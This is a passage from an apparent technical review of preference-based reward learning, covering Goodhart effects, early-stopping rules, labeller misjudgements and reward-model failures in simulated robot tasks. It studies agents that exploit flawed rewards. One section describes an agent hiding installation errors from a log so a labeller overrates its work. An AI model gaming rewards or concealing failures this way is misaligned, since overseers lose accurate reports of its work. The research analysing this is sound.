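The endpoint can be very sensitive to the learned reward. If the cleaning robot's learned reward for pushing were −0.01, the robot would end at the owner's favourite corner, with a true return of 2. With a reward of +0.01, it would end at the corner with a true return of 1, even though the learned arrow would have turned by only about half a degree. Karwowski and colleagues found a similar jump in an example with two states and two actions, where the drop appeared once the reward differed enough from the true one to move the best policy to another corner.

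### How often the true return fell in simulations

To find out how common this is, Karwowski and colleagues generated small environments in which they could calculate everything. These were square grids with sides of 2 to 14 cells, grids with a cliff that the agent could slip off, random environments with 2 to 512 states, and branching trees up to nine levels deep. They also varied how heavily the agent discounted later rewards and how many rewards were zero.

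The mathematical results use two measures of optimisation pressure. The first adds a bonus for acting randomly to the reward and then finds the best policy, with a smaller bonus meaning more pressure. The second calculates the long-run value of every action and chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(value/α), where a smaller α means more pressure. In both cases, increasing the pressure moves the policy from purely random to optimal for the reward being optimised.

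For the cleaning robot, the two methods give identical results because its choices don't affect what it meets next. The true return rises from 0.5 to a peak of about 1.09 when α is about 0.6, then falls to 1. These policies bypass the corner that steepest ascent would pass through, so the true return drops by 0.09 instead of 0.25.

The size of a drop is the highest true return at any pressure minus the true return at full pressure, on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The robot's true returns range from −1 to 2, so its drop of 0.09 is 0.03 on this scale. A dip that recovers completely counts as no drop. A true return that fell from the start would count as a drop, although Karwowski and colleagues expect an initial rise in almost all cases where the angle is below 90°.

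The true return dropped in 19.3% of experiments, across 30,400 data points covering both measures of pressure. The researchers calculated the true return at 27 levels of pressure, so they could observe both the rise and the fall. However, they computed the policy at each level separately, so the levels are not successive moments in a single training run.

The simulation used randomly generated rewards, not rewards learned from preferences. For each environment, the researchers drew two random rewards, treated one as the true reward, and mixed the two in varying proportions to produce ten proxies for the agent to maximise in place of the true reward. Mixing rewards spreads the errors across the whole environment instead of concentrating them where comparisons are missing. The 19.3% figure also depends on the combination of environments and settings tested. It shows that the effect can occur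 without a specially designed reward, but it does not estimate how often preference-based training goes wrong.

In further tests on random environments, Karwowski and colleagues varied one feature at a time. A larger angle between the rewards went with an earlier peak in true return and a larger drop after it. The correlation between the angle and the size of the drop was 0.29, so the angle accounted for only about 8% of the variation in drop size. Agents that gave less weight to distant rewards had slightly smaller drops, and the number of states made no significant difference.

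### When to stop

The geometry also suggests when to stop training. Suppose the true reward is unknown but lies within an angle θ of the learned reward, and the policy is moving at an angle φ to the learned reward. The angle between the true reward and the policy's movement could then be as large as φ + θ. If that sum exceeds 90°, the next step could lower the true return.

The condition φ + θ > 90° is equivalent to cos φ < sin θ. And cos φ is easy to obtain, because the learned return gained per unit of distance equals cos φ times the length of the projected learned reward. The rule is therefore to stop before the first step for which

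gain in learned return / distance moved < sin θ × length of learned reward.

(The pseudocode in the paper has this inequality the wrong way round.)

For the cleaning robot, sin θ is 0.8 and the learned arrow has length √5, so the threshold is 1.79. The first stretch gains 2.24 per unit of distance, which is above the threshold, but the stretch along the edge gains only 1. The rule therefore stops the robot at the edge, where the true return peaks at 1.25.

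Up to the stopping point, the return under any reward function within the angle θ of the learned one cannot have fallen. Karwowski and colleagues also prove that if the gain per unit of distance never increases along the path, the stopping rule picks the policy on that path with the highest worst-case true return. A separate result shows that the highest worst-case true return among all policies comes from replacing the learned return with an objective that penalises the part of the occupancy measure perpendicular to the learned reward, and maximising that.

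Stopping training to protect against the worst case can also lower the true return. A different owner might care most about getting through quickly, with a true reward of 0.4 for cleaning and 2.2 for pushing past. The arrow for this reward also lies 53° from the learned one, but on the other side. The rule stops the robot at the same point, where this owner's return is 2.05, although further training would have raised it to 2.6. The first owner gains 0.25 from stopping and the second loses 0.55, and there is no way to tell from the learned reward which of them the robot is working for.

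Karwowski and colleagues give a limit on the total loss. If both rewards have length 1,

regret ≤ diameter of the polytope − distance from start to finish × cos θ,

where regret is the plain difference in true return. For the first owner the limit is 1.08 and the actual regret is 0.34, so it is rather loose.

The formula's limit on regret holds if the robot stops where it first meets the edge, but it can fail if training continues. The proof uses cos θ as the rate of true reward over the whole distance from start to finish, and that rate is exact only on the first straight stretch. If the robot met ten people for every dirty patch, the square would become a rectangle ten times as tall as it is wide. A robot that began by cleaning half the time and pushing past 1% of the time, and that trained all the way to the end, would then have a regret of 4.47, above the formula's limit of 4.10.

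### What stopping early cost

In the simulations, the stopping rule prevented a drop in every case. The researchers had expected to lose some true reward in exchange, but the amount surprised them. These are the losses with the first measure of pressure (the second gave similar results):

| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss | Largest gain from stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10% | 0.1% | 43% |
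| Tree | 20% | 10% | 49% |
| Grid | 29% | 21% | 21% |
| Grid with a penalty-free path | 41% | 36% | 62% |
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% | 14% |

Every type of environment also had runs that lost practically all the true reward. Losses tended to be lower when the angle was small. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method for cases where avoiding a decline matters more than good average performance.

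A reader of the blog post accompanying *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* suspected that the rule would stop training too soon to be useful. In the video game Mario, an agent rewarded for moving right at first falls into pits more often than one that presses buttons at random. A reward for falling into pits would therefore rise at first and then fall once the agent learned to jump, so a rule that protected every such reward would stop training before the first obstacle. Another commenter replied that a limit on the angle θ excludes rewards so opposed to the intended one. This is true if the limit is tight, so the method is only as useful as the available estimate of θ.

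### Finding the angle

In a simulation with a known true reward, θ can be calculated. In practice someone has to estimate it, and an underestimate can leave the agent as badly off as it would be without the rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating θ from the amount of training data or a limited number of expert judgements.

Skalse, Motwani and colleagues estimated distances between rewards by sampling in Reacher, a simulated robot arm. One of their rewards was an altered version of the original that ranks all policies in the same order, so the real distance was 0. The estimate was about 0.9 out of a maximum of 2, which corresponds to an angle of 53°. They attribute the error to noise, which always adds to the distance in their calculation. The estimates still put the test rewards in the expected order of similarity, but the stopping rule depends on the size of the angle. With this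 estimate, the rule would treat a perfect reward as if it were as wrong as the cleaning robot's.

A more basic difficulty with preference data is generalisation. In the discussion of the same blog post, the researcher John Wentworth argued that Goodhart's law is about generalisation, not approximation, because maximising a measure that is nearly right everywhere does little harm. In his examples, the measure fails completely in a new situation, as when the British paid a bounty for dead snakes and people began to farm them.

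One of the paper's authors accepted much of this and explained that the angle weights all states and actions equally, including those that no current policy visits. In the earlier example of an agent on a line, the learned and true rewards are identical on the labelled left half, so the angle between them is zero there, but over the whole line it is exactly 90°. An engineer with comparisons from only the left half would have no evidence of the larger angle. With the correct angle, the rule would stop the agent before its true return had improved at all if the agent began by choosing its position at random.

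### What the geometry leaves out

Steepest ascent assumes that the agent can directly adjust the frequency of each action in each state. A neural network cannot do this because changing its parameters affects its behaviour in many states at once. Simpler policies also follow different paths. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) notes that policies using the common softmax function to turn scores into probabilities face a non-concave problem even when every state and action has its own parameter. *Fisher-Rao Gradient Flows of Linear Programs and State-Action Natural Policy Gradients* (2024) analyses a training method that climbs within the same polytope but measures distance differently, which changes the direction of fastest improvement.

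The stopping rule remains safe on these other routes if θ is correct, since it checks each step separately, but it may stop at a worse point. It also requires the occupancy measure. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating this from recorded runs, which may be resource-intensive and noisy, or solving a system of linear equations, at least approximately in large environments. Even in their small environments, they could not compute the exact path of steepest ascent, so they used the two measures of pressure as approximations.

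Steepest ascent also leaves out exploration. An agent that follows it already knows what every action would lead to, whereas a real agent has to discover this. On the line, the true return rose because the agent started at the far left and came across better positions first, although the angle between the rewards was too large to guarantee any improvement. An agent that explores little may also never find the policies that exploit an error. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves the related result that even a reward carrying little information about the true one can improve on existing performance if the agent's capabilities are limited enough.

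The learned reward in this geometry also stays fixed, whereas in the full training loop new comparisons keep changing its direction. Karwowski and colleagues sketch an algorithm for this case. The agent trains until the stopping rule applies, then obtains a more accurate reward and a smaller limit on the angle, and continues. They prove that the algorithm ends at the best policy for the true reward if each new limit is correct and the limits shrink towards zero. They did not test it experimentally, and ordinary preference learning does not provide such limits.

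## Analyses of flawed human judgements

New comparisons can correct a learned reward only if people's choices reflect the true reward. Someone may instead choose a segment because it looks like a good start, because they overestimate the agent's skill, or because the recording leaves out a mistake. Collecting more labels tends to average out random slips, such as pressing the wrong button, but not these misjudgements, and a reward model that fits the labels perfectly will reproduce them.

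### Mistaking a step towards the goal for the goal

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a task with three states. The agent spends much of its time in a "common state", where the reward is 0. From there it must pass through an "instrumental goal", where the reward is −1, to reach the "terminal goal", which is what the person wants and has a reward of M. In the first two states, the agent can stay put or try to move on. Trying to leave the common state succeeds only with a small probability ε, but trying to leave the instrumental goal always succeeds. The terminal goal always leads back to the common state. The person wants the highest long-run average reward per step.

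Suppose M is 20 and ε is 1/15. An agent that always moves on spends 15 of every 17 steps in the common state and one step in each of the others. It earns 19 points per 17 steps, or 1.12 per step, the best possible average. An agent that goes to the instrumental goal and stays there gets the worst average, −1 per step.

Someone watching might still be pleased to see the agent reach the instrumental goal, because the 20 points are only one move away. This state has a low reward but a high value, meaning the total reward, relative to the long-run average, that an optimal agent can expect from there. If the common state has a value of 0, the instrumental goal has a value of 16.8 and the terminal goal 18.9. Marklund and colleagues say that a learned reward conflates reward and value to degree β if, apart from its scale and an added constant,

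learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value.

The table compares the two policies at different values of β:

| β | Learned average, always moving on | Learned average, staying at the instrumental goal | True average of the policy with the higher learned average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.12 | −1.00 | 1.12 |
| 0.10 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 1.12 |
| 0.15 | 1.26 | 1.66 | −1.00 |
| 1 | 2.10 | 16.76 | −1.00 |

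The switch happens at a β of about 0.13. If M were 1,000 and ε were 1/1,000, a β of 0.002 would be enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed β above zero leads to the worst possible policy if M is large enough and ε small enough. The reward for the terminal goal is large, but the agent can collect it only occasionally, while a small reward for the instrumental goal is available at every step.

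They expect the same problem in any environment where some states offer a high reward but the agent cannot visit them often, and others offer a high value and a well-below-average reward but the agent can visit them as often as it likes. One of their hypothetical examples is an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Resisting a compulsion for a minute is a step towards a cure, and the therapist can prompt a patient to do it repeatedly. A cure ends the therapy, so the therapist gets no further reward.

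Marklund and colleagues compare only optimal policies, so they do not show how performance would change during training. But in this task, steepest ascent, the idealised procedure that Karwowski and colleagues analysed, first raises the true reward and then lowers it. If β is 0.15 and the agent begins by choosing at random, then adjusts the share of time it spends in each state, its average true reward rises from 0.55 to the maximum of 1.12, then falls to −1. The angle between the true and learned rewards, measured over these shares of time, is only about 7°.

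A simple account of how people choose shows how a large β could arise. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, Marklund and Van Roy (2024) propose that people add up the rewards in a segment and then add the value of the state where it ends. The standard fit assumes that only the rewards count. Suppose people compare single steps that start from the same state, and these comparisons link all the states together. Marklund and colleagues prove that with unlimited comparisons, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. With β at 1 and ε still at 1/15, any M above about 1.08 makes the agent stay at the instrumental goal. With longer segments, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

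More comparisons of this kind would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. A fit that includes the value term could do better, since *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* shows that one can infer people's goals from such choices whatever they believe about the future. Marklund and colleagues warn that perfect separation may be too difficult in practice, and a small remaining β can be enough to cause the failure.

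Marklund and colleagues did not run a study with people. The closest thing to evidence they offer comes from experiments by Ibarz and colleagues on the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. The agent had to use a ladder on its way to a key, but the learned reward was high when it climbed, and it stayed on the top rung indefinitely. This fits the theory, but nobody tested whether the labellers' hopes for what came next had caused it. The theorem about small values of β also covers only the three-state task, and Marklund and colleagues expect their exact definition of conflation to be too strict for real tasks.

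### Judging decisions instead of rewards

In the corridor with the charging dock on tile 6, suppose segment A shows the robot moving right from tiles 1, 2 and 3, and segment B shows it moving left from tiles 5, 4 and 3. The true rewards total −12 for A and −6 for B. The standard Bradley–Terry fit therefore predicts that people will almost always choose B, even though B shows the robot driving away from its dock.

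Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people judge how good the decisions in a segment are. They measure each decision by its optimal advantage:

optimal advantage = (expected return from taking this action and acting optimally afterwards) − (expected return from acting optimally straight away).

When the robot is d tiles from the dock, the optimal advantage is 0 for moving towards it, −d for staying put, and −(2d + 1) for moving away. The regret of a segment is the negative of the sum of its advantages, so it is 0 for A and 3 + 5 + 7 = 15 for B. The earlier theorems used the regret of a whole policy instead. People who choose by segment regret would pick A.

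When people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry formula with the optimal advantage in place of the reward, a standard fit cannot distinguish them from choices based on reward. It therefore recovers an approximation of the optimal advantage function, and the agent trains on that as if it were a reward.

The exact function would be harmless. In every state, the best action scores 0 and any worse action scores less than 0, so no policy can total more than 0, and a policy reaches 0 only by taking an optimal action at every step. This holds however heavily the agent discounts later rewards.

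The result differs from the previous example because the advantage leaves out the value of the state the agent was already in. When every action has a certain outcome, the only difference between the sum that Marklund and Van Roy propose and negative regret is that negative regret also subtracts the value of the segment's first state. An agent that stays at the instrumental goal is in a promising position, but it was already there one step earlier. Each extra step there earns 16.8 points if the value function serves as the reward, while the optimal advantage of staying is −2.12.

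An approximation causes trouble when the best score in some state is not exactly 0. Suppose a delivery van can circle a block back to where it started. If the learned scores around this loop add up to more than 0, the van can collect unlimited reward by circling forever and never making the delivery. If every loop adds up to less than 0, the agent will try to end the task, even when it should continue.

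Comparisons between segments of equal length cannot reveal whether a learned reward is too high by the same amount at every step, because the extra amount adds equally to both totals and cancels. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* gives the example of a task with a reward of −1 per step until the agent reaches a goal. If the learned reward is 2 points too high at every step, the agent receives +1 per step and avoids the goal so that it can keep collecting reward.

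Knox and colleagues reduced the problem by extending segments past the end of the task, where every further step has a true reward of 0. In simulations, this moved the best scores closer to 0, and using more comparisons moved them closer still, but they did not reach it. Another option is to skip reinforcement learning and have the agent take the action with the highest score in each state, since adding a constant to every score does not change which action is highest. Chatbot training usually treats a whole answer as one action, so there is no loop to exploit.

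The errors often did not hurt performance. In 1,080 simulations, Knox and colleagues compared using the learned function as a reward with taking its highest-scoring action directly. The two methods performed differently in only 75 runs, and the sign of the best loop's total reward correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of them. They compared finished policies, so the results don't show whether any agent improved before it started circling or ended the task too soon.

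*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* presents evidence that regret describes people's choices better than summed reward does. In the study, 50 people made 1,812 choices between segments of a delivery van driving on a grid. The average cross-entropy loss on held-out choices was 0.57 for the regret model, 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. The researchers had taught participants the true reward in advance, as amounts of money, so that they could separate how people chose from what people wanted.

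More human labels helped even the less accurate summed-reward model. With about 180 or more labels, both it and the regret model always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model succeeded more often with fewer labels. However, the researchers had picked some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs it produced policies that did worse than driving at random.

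### Misjudging what the agent can do

Even someone who judges decisions well has to assume something about what the agent will do next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car that can reach its destination by a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from the edge. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but if the trained agent will sometimes swerve, the person should prefer the longer road, even though the recordings of both routes show a safe journey.

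Knox and colleagues define regret by assuming optimal behaviour after each action. Dandekar and colleagues instead assume the behaviour that the labeller expects from the agent after training. In their simplest case, a safe action earns 0, and a risky one leads to a state where the agent can choose to win or lose. A labeller who expects the agent to win will favour the risky action. If the trained agent loses more than half the time, it would have done better with the safe one.

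In this analysis, the ideal labeller holds whatever belief leads to the best policy that training can produce from the given pairs. If a labeller misjudges the return of one action in one state by δ, the policy loses at most δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.99, that is up to 100 times the misjudgement. The proof assumes noise-free labels on single steps and an agent that follows all of them.

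To test the idea, Dandekar and colleagues simulated an agent on a grid of 49 cells with a goal and two cliff cells. The agent made a random move in a fixed share of its steps, and the simulated labeller assumed a share that could be right or wrong. These were the average returns:

| Random moves the labeller assumed | Agent with 0% | Agent with 10% | Agent with 30% | Agent with 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
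| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The correct assumption gave the best result for three of the four agents. For the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, labels meant for a perfect agent worked better than accurate ones. Returns also did not fall steadily as the assumption got further from the truth, so the experiment only partly supports the theory.

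More comparisons help in one special case, when noise-free labels are unlimited and the agent can learn and carry out any policy. The labeller should then assume optimal behaviour, and what is best in principle is also best for this agent. If the agent will always make mistakes, extra labels from someone who assumes it makes none will continue to favour the cliff road.

The experiment provides little evidence about whether returns rise and then fall during training, because its results include only the returns after training and its method trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate learned reward. But an agent's skill changes during training, so advice that suits it at one stage may not suit it at another. Dandekar and colleagues suggest showing labellers recordings of the current agent between rounds of feedback.

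They also tested whether beliefs affect real people's choices. One group watched a simulated car drive well, another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third watched neither video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of recorded drives, all legal, with one drive in each pair faster and the other more cautious. After exclusions, each group had 46 people, and the analysis included only answers given with extreme confidence. Those who had seen the crashes favoured caution more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), but the effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from the third. The study supports the claim that beliefs change preferences, but it does not show that the change leads to worse behaviour, because nobody trained an agent on these labels.

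### Seeing only part of what happened

A labeller may also choose sensibly from a recording that omits something important. Scott Emmons, who worked on a mathematical analysis of this problem, gave a childhood example in his interview with Filan, *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. A child whose parents want a clean house can sweep the dirt under the couch. The parents see a clean floor and think the job went better than it did.

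The analysis itself is by Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They assume that the labeller considers everything that could have produced the recording, gives each possibility a probability, and averages the true returns. This average is the apparent return. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, or 0 if it does not exceed it. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. It follows that

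apparent return = true return + overestimation − underestimation.

Lang and colleagues prove that if the same events always produce the same recording, fitting rewards to unlimited comparisons with a standard method recovers the return as it appears to the labeller, up to a constant. The agent can therefore raise its learned return by doing the task better, by making the labeller overestimate the true return more, or by making the labeller underestimate it less.

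In their main example, an agent installs a graphics driver and then tries to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The labeller sees only a log, and the agent can add a command that keeps error messages out of it. The true return is 1 for installing only the driver and 11 for installing both. If the CUDA installation fails, the return is −4 when the error appears in the log and −5 when the agent hides it.

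Suppose the installation succeeds half the time. When CUDA does not appear in the log, the labeller thinks it equally likely that the agent never tried to install it, for a return of 1, or hid a failure, for a return of −5. The apparent return is the average, −2. This makes a hidden failure look 3 points better than it is, and 2 points better than a failure that the agent reports.

| What the agent does | Learned return | True return |
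|---|---|---|
| Installs the driver and stops | −2 | 1 |
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 4.5 | 3 |

The agent learns to hide errors even though the labeller is quite suspicious. Hiding them gives the highest learned return unless the labeller puts the chance of a hidden failure above 83%.

Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation". The term does not imply intent, since the agent can find the trick by trial and error. They also describe "overjustification", in which the agent gives up true return to correct an underestimate. Emmons's example is a child who carries the broom through the living room to show parents who are trying to watch television that the cleaning is under way. Their main theorem is that a policy with the highest apparent return must show at least one of these behaviours, compared with a truly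 optimal policy, if no truly optimal policy has an equally high apparent return.

An agent that discovered the three options in the order of the table would improve from 1 to 3.5 and then decline to 3. One that discovered error hiding before honest logging would go straight from 1 to 3 and never decline. The theory describes only the final policy, so it cannot be used to predict which path is more likely.

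Even unlimited comparisons do not remove the error, because the labeller makes the same mistake every time. Lang and colleagues therefore considered fitting the reward in a way that accounts for what the labeller saw and believed. This sometimes recovers the true return. It cannot do so in the CUDA example, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had switched error messages off. The labels determine only an average of the rewards for these two cases, so the learned reward could wrongly be very high for success with error messages switched off.

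The corrected fit found the optimal policy in three of four simulated settings where the standard fit had failed. The paper attributes one of those successes to luck, because the labels left the reward ambiguous in that setting, as they did in the one where the corrected fit failed. The method also requires a description of the labeller's beliefs, which someone would have to estimate in practice. If the labels leave no ambiguity, small errors in that estimate cause only small errors in the learned return.

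All the labellers in these tests were simulated, but Lang and colleagues cite a 2017 report in which human evaluators misinterpreted the movements of a simulated robot hand. They suggest combining many cheap labels based on partial recordings with a smaller number from people who can see everything, or letting labellers question the agent about what the recording leaves out. Nobody yet knows how to ensure that the agent answers truthfully.

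## Experiments with a fixed learned reward

A simulated labeller avoids these misjudgements by adding up the true reward of each trajectory and picking the one with the higher total. Several groups have trained reward models that predict its choices almost perfectly, yet agents trained on those models still failed. In the experiments below, the reward stays fixed once the agent starts to maximise it, so a changing reward cannot explain the failures.

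### Accurate predictions, failed tasks

Tien and colleagues worked mainly with three simulated robot tasks. In Reacher, an arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target. In Feeding, a larger arm has to bring a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth. In Itch Scratching, it has to scratch a spot on a person's arm.

To get trajectories of varying quality, the researchers took a policy trained on the true reward and made it act at random in anything from none to all of its steps. Pairing up 324 such trajectories in every possible way gave 52,326 comparisons. A small neural network learned the reward from these, with access to all the information it needed to work out the true reward. A new agent then trained on the learned reward for one million steps. The results are averages over three runs:

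| Task | Test accuracy | Success rate, trained on learned reward | Success rate, trained on true reward | Learned return of first policy | Learned return of second policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 0.966 | 0.100 | 0.827 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 0.976 | 0.603 | 0.990 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Itch Scratching | 0.928 | 0.013 | 0.970 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

Test accuracy is the share of 1,770 comparisons between new trajectories that the reward model ranked correctly. In every task, the learned reward gave the worse policy a higher return than the better one, so this was not a failure of the training algorithm.

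In Reacher, the agent folded its arm and spun it as fast as it could. High speed was very weakly correlated with high reward in the labelled data, and the model learned this correlation. Suppose the model adds 0.01 points per unit of speed, and the arm never exceeds 5 units in the labelled trajectories. Speed then adds at most 0.05 points to any step in those trajectories, which rarely changes the ranking of two of them, but it adds 2 points per step when the arm spins at 200 units. These numbers are invented, but Tien and colleagues found the same combination of a small weight and a very large range of speeds. The model also had the wrong sign for one component of the distance to the target.

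The feeding robot's learned reward had the same flaw as that of the agent on the line, which was x when the true reward was −|x|. Nearly all the labelled trajectories approached the mouth from the front, where the distance and the signed difference between the positions of the spoon and the mouth both fall as the spoon moves forward. The model learned to reward a lower signed difference, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the patient's head and beyond. The scratching robot had a similar problem with signed differences. Its reward also put too much weight on the movement of two joints, and the robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

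Tien and colleagues published only final scores for these runs, which show that training ended badly but not whether the agents were ever on course for a better result.

### Features that happen to go with success

Eight of the 13 numbers that describe each step in Reacher, including the joint angles and speeds, are irrelevant to the true reward. Removing these improved the policy greatly, and the gain was almost proportional to the number removed. The same change did not help in Feeding, because the signed difference that caused the model's errors there is also needed to locate the mouth.

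Chen, Toyer and Shkurti built six small grid tasks around such coincidences for *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024). In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stands still. In labelled trajectories that go straight to the goal and stop there, calm water is a good sign that the agent has arrived, but an agent can calm the water anywhere by standing still.

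The researchers fitted a reward to 300 or 600 comparisons, depending on the task, then trained an agent on it for 500,000 steps. Results varied widely between runs. In one task with lava in the agent's way, the average return was 8.7 with a standard deviation of 12.8, because the reward model learned the right goal in some runs and the wrong one in others. In a separate test, the standard method failed in six of 25 runs, so the coincidence makes failure possible, but most runs still succeeded.

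Chen and colleagues also tried a more selective query method, which looks for the trajectory whose rank would be most informative for the reward model, finds its place in a sorted list, and derives further comparisons from the list's order. It failed in two of 25 runs, compared with six for the standard method, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.08). The standard method became equally steady with 1,500 comparisons, five times as many as in the main experiment. The paper includes learning curves for all six tasks, but its analysis covers final returns and failure rates.

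A more recent experiment confirms that irrelevant features can mislead a reward model, and separates cases where extra comparisons help from cases where they do not. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, had a simulated robot handle the larger of two cubes. For each task, the larger cube always had the same colour in the labelled data. The researchers then swapped the colours and measured how many comparisons the reward model still ranked correctly:

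| Task and input | Familiar colours | Swapped colours |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up, from measurements of the scene | 98.0% | 54.0% |
| Pushing, from measurements of the scene | 100% | 98.7% |
| Picking up, from images | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Pulling, from images | 100% | 5.3% |

An accuracy far below 50% means the model mostly followed the colour. When the standard method learned two tasks together, increasing the data from 200 to 2,000 comparisons per task barely helped, presumably because every new comparison within a task contained the same coincidence. Chen and colleagues' data were less uniform, so extra comparisons could include counterexamples.

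Hwang and colleagues got better results by giving a reason with each choice, such as "the cube is larger". Their method splits the model's representation of a trajectory into a part that matches the reason and a remainder, and trains the first part to explain the choice. Accuracy with swapped colours in the first task rose to 82%, or 91% with 2,000 comparisons. A program supplied both the choices and the reasons, so it is unclear how well the method would work with the vaguer reasons people give. The researchers, rather than an exploring agent, changed the situation, and they measured only finished policies.

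### Wrong labels and missing information

Tien and colleagues also made their simulated labeller less reliable. In one version it chose between trajectories with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula, which made about 3% of the labels wrong. In others it flipped 10% of the labels, gave less weight to earlier steps, or skipped pairs in which both trajectories were poor. Policies became much worse even though test accuracy stayed high. For example, one reward model with 99.5% accuracy on validation data led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

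With noisy labels, more comparisons even appeared to make the policy worse, though the share of wrong labels hardly changed. This is surprising because the standard fit assumes exactly this kind of noise and should become more accurate with more data. Few other results suggest that extra labels, rather than extra training, do harm. But this one rests on very few runs and needs repeating before anyone generalizes from it.

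Missing information did more damage. In Feeding, the researchers hid the inputs that describe what happens to the food. An agent trained on the true reward still succeeded in 99.0% of trials without seeing them, so the task itself remained feasible. The learned reward, however, led to success in only 4.0% of trials, compared with 97.3% when the model had full information. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. (The figure of 97.3% is well above the 60.3% in the main experiment, which also gave the model full information. The exact success rates evidently depend on details of the runs.)

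In Itch Scratching, the reward model's inputs contained all the relevant information, but the model could not learn to combine them. A movement counts as a scratch only if the tool touches the right spot, has moved far enough since the last contact and does not press too hard. Tien and colleagues tried more data, larger models, perfect labels and fewer irrelevant inputs, but none was enough. When they added a single input that recorded whether a scratch had occurred, performance improved greatly. The designer of a real system can add such an input only if they already know which combination matters.

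### Larger models and more comparisons

Making the reward model larger did not reliably help. Performance improved steadily with model size only in Feeding, and only with the largest dataset. In Reacher, performance first improved with model size and then fell below that of the smallest model. On small datasets, larger models tended to do worse.

More comparisons were a better investment, though not always a good one. These are the success rates with error-free labels:

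| Comparisons | Reacher | Feeding | Itch Scratching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 0.040 | 0.057 | 0.000 |
| 7,140 | 0.053 | 0.437 | 0.003 |
| 52,326 | 0.100 | 0.603 | 0.013 |

The choice of measure can matter a lot, as in Reacher, where the success rate more than doubled but the average true return fell from −13.3 with the smallest dataset to −42.7 with the largest. Reacher's true reward also penalises large forces at the joints, and the arm can incur a large penalty for these forces in trials where it misses the target.

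HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, is an exception to the general failure. With 780 comparisons, the learned reward was higher for the worse policy. With 7,140 it was about equal for the two policies, and with 52,326 it was clearly higher for the better one. The agent trained on the learned reward from the largest dataset still succeeded in only 33% of trials, compared with 86% for the agent trained on the true reward, but the training algorithm caused this shortfall. Tien and colleagues attribute the better learned reward to the simplicity of the task, in which the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which the model receives as an input.

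### Right on the labelled data, wrong on the agent's

To find out where the learned rewards went wrong, Tien and colleagues measured how far they were from the true reward. They used the EPIC distance, which ignores differences of scale and other changes that leave the best policy the same. It is 0 for equivalent rewards and at most 1. The result depends on which states and actions go into the calculation, so they did it once with the data the reward model had learned from and once with the data from the agent's training:

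| Reward model | Distance on labelled data | Distance on the agent's data |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller network | 0.233 | 0.598 |
| Larger network | 0.210 | 0.707 |
| Feeding, error-free labels | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Feeding, noisy labels | 0.136 | 0.164 |

On the labelled data, the larger network looks better than the smaller one, and the noisy labels look better than the error-free ones. Both rankings are reversed on the agent's data, so anyone who chose a reward model by its fit to the labelled data would have picked the worse one in both comparisons. That test would still have caught the model that could not see the food, because its distance was about 0.7 on both datasets.

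The researchers also estimated how different the two sets of data were by training a network to tell them apart and calculating a KL divergence from its outputs. Hiding the food raised the divergence from 4.7 to 45.7. In Itch Scratching, it was 15.6 without the extra input and 8.6 with it. But in Feeding, removing irrelevant features raised it from 4.7 to 7.0 without making the robot much better or worse. Distribution shift often accompanies a bad reward, but we can't tell how bad the reward is from the size of the shift alone.

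An obvious response is to penalise the agent for leaving the labelled data. Tien and colleagues reduced the learned reward by an estimate of the agent's divergence from that data, trying four penalty strengths from 0.01 to 10. None helped, and performance got even worse. The network that estimated the divergence had finished training before the agent started, so it was also a fixed model that the agent could exploit. The failure is therefore stronger evidence against this way of calculating the penalty than against penalties in general.

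### New agents on old rewards

In their main experiments, Tien and colleagues collected all the comparisons before training. McKinney and colleagues took reward models that had been trained alongside an agent, as is usual, then froze them and used them to train new agents from scratch.

The experiments used HalfCheetah, with 2,000 simulated comparisons in every run. They varied only how long the first agent trained between rounds of comparisons, for a total of one million to eight million steps. Each setting produced ten learned rewards, and five new agents trained on each reward. Longer training improved the first agent, as expected, but the new agents performed worse.

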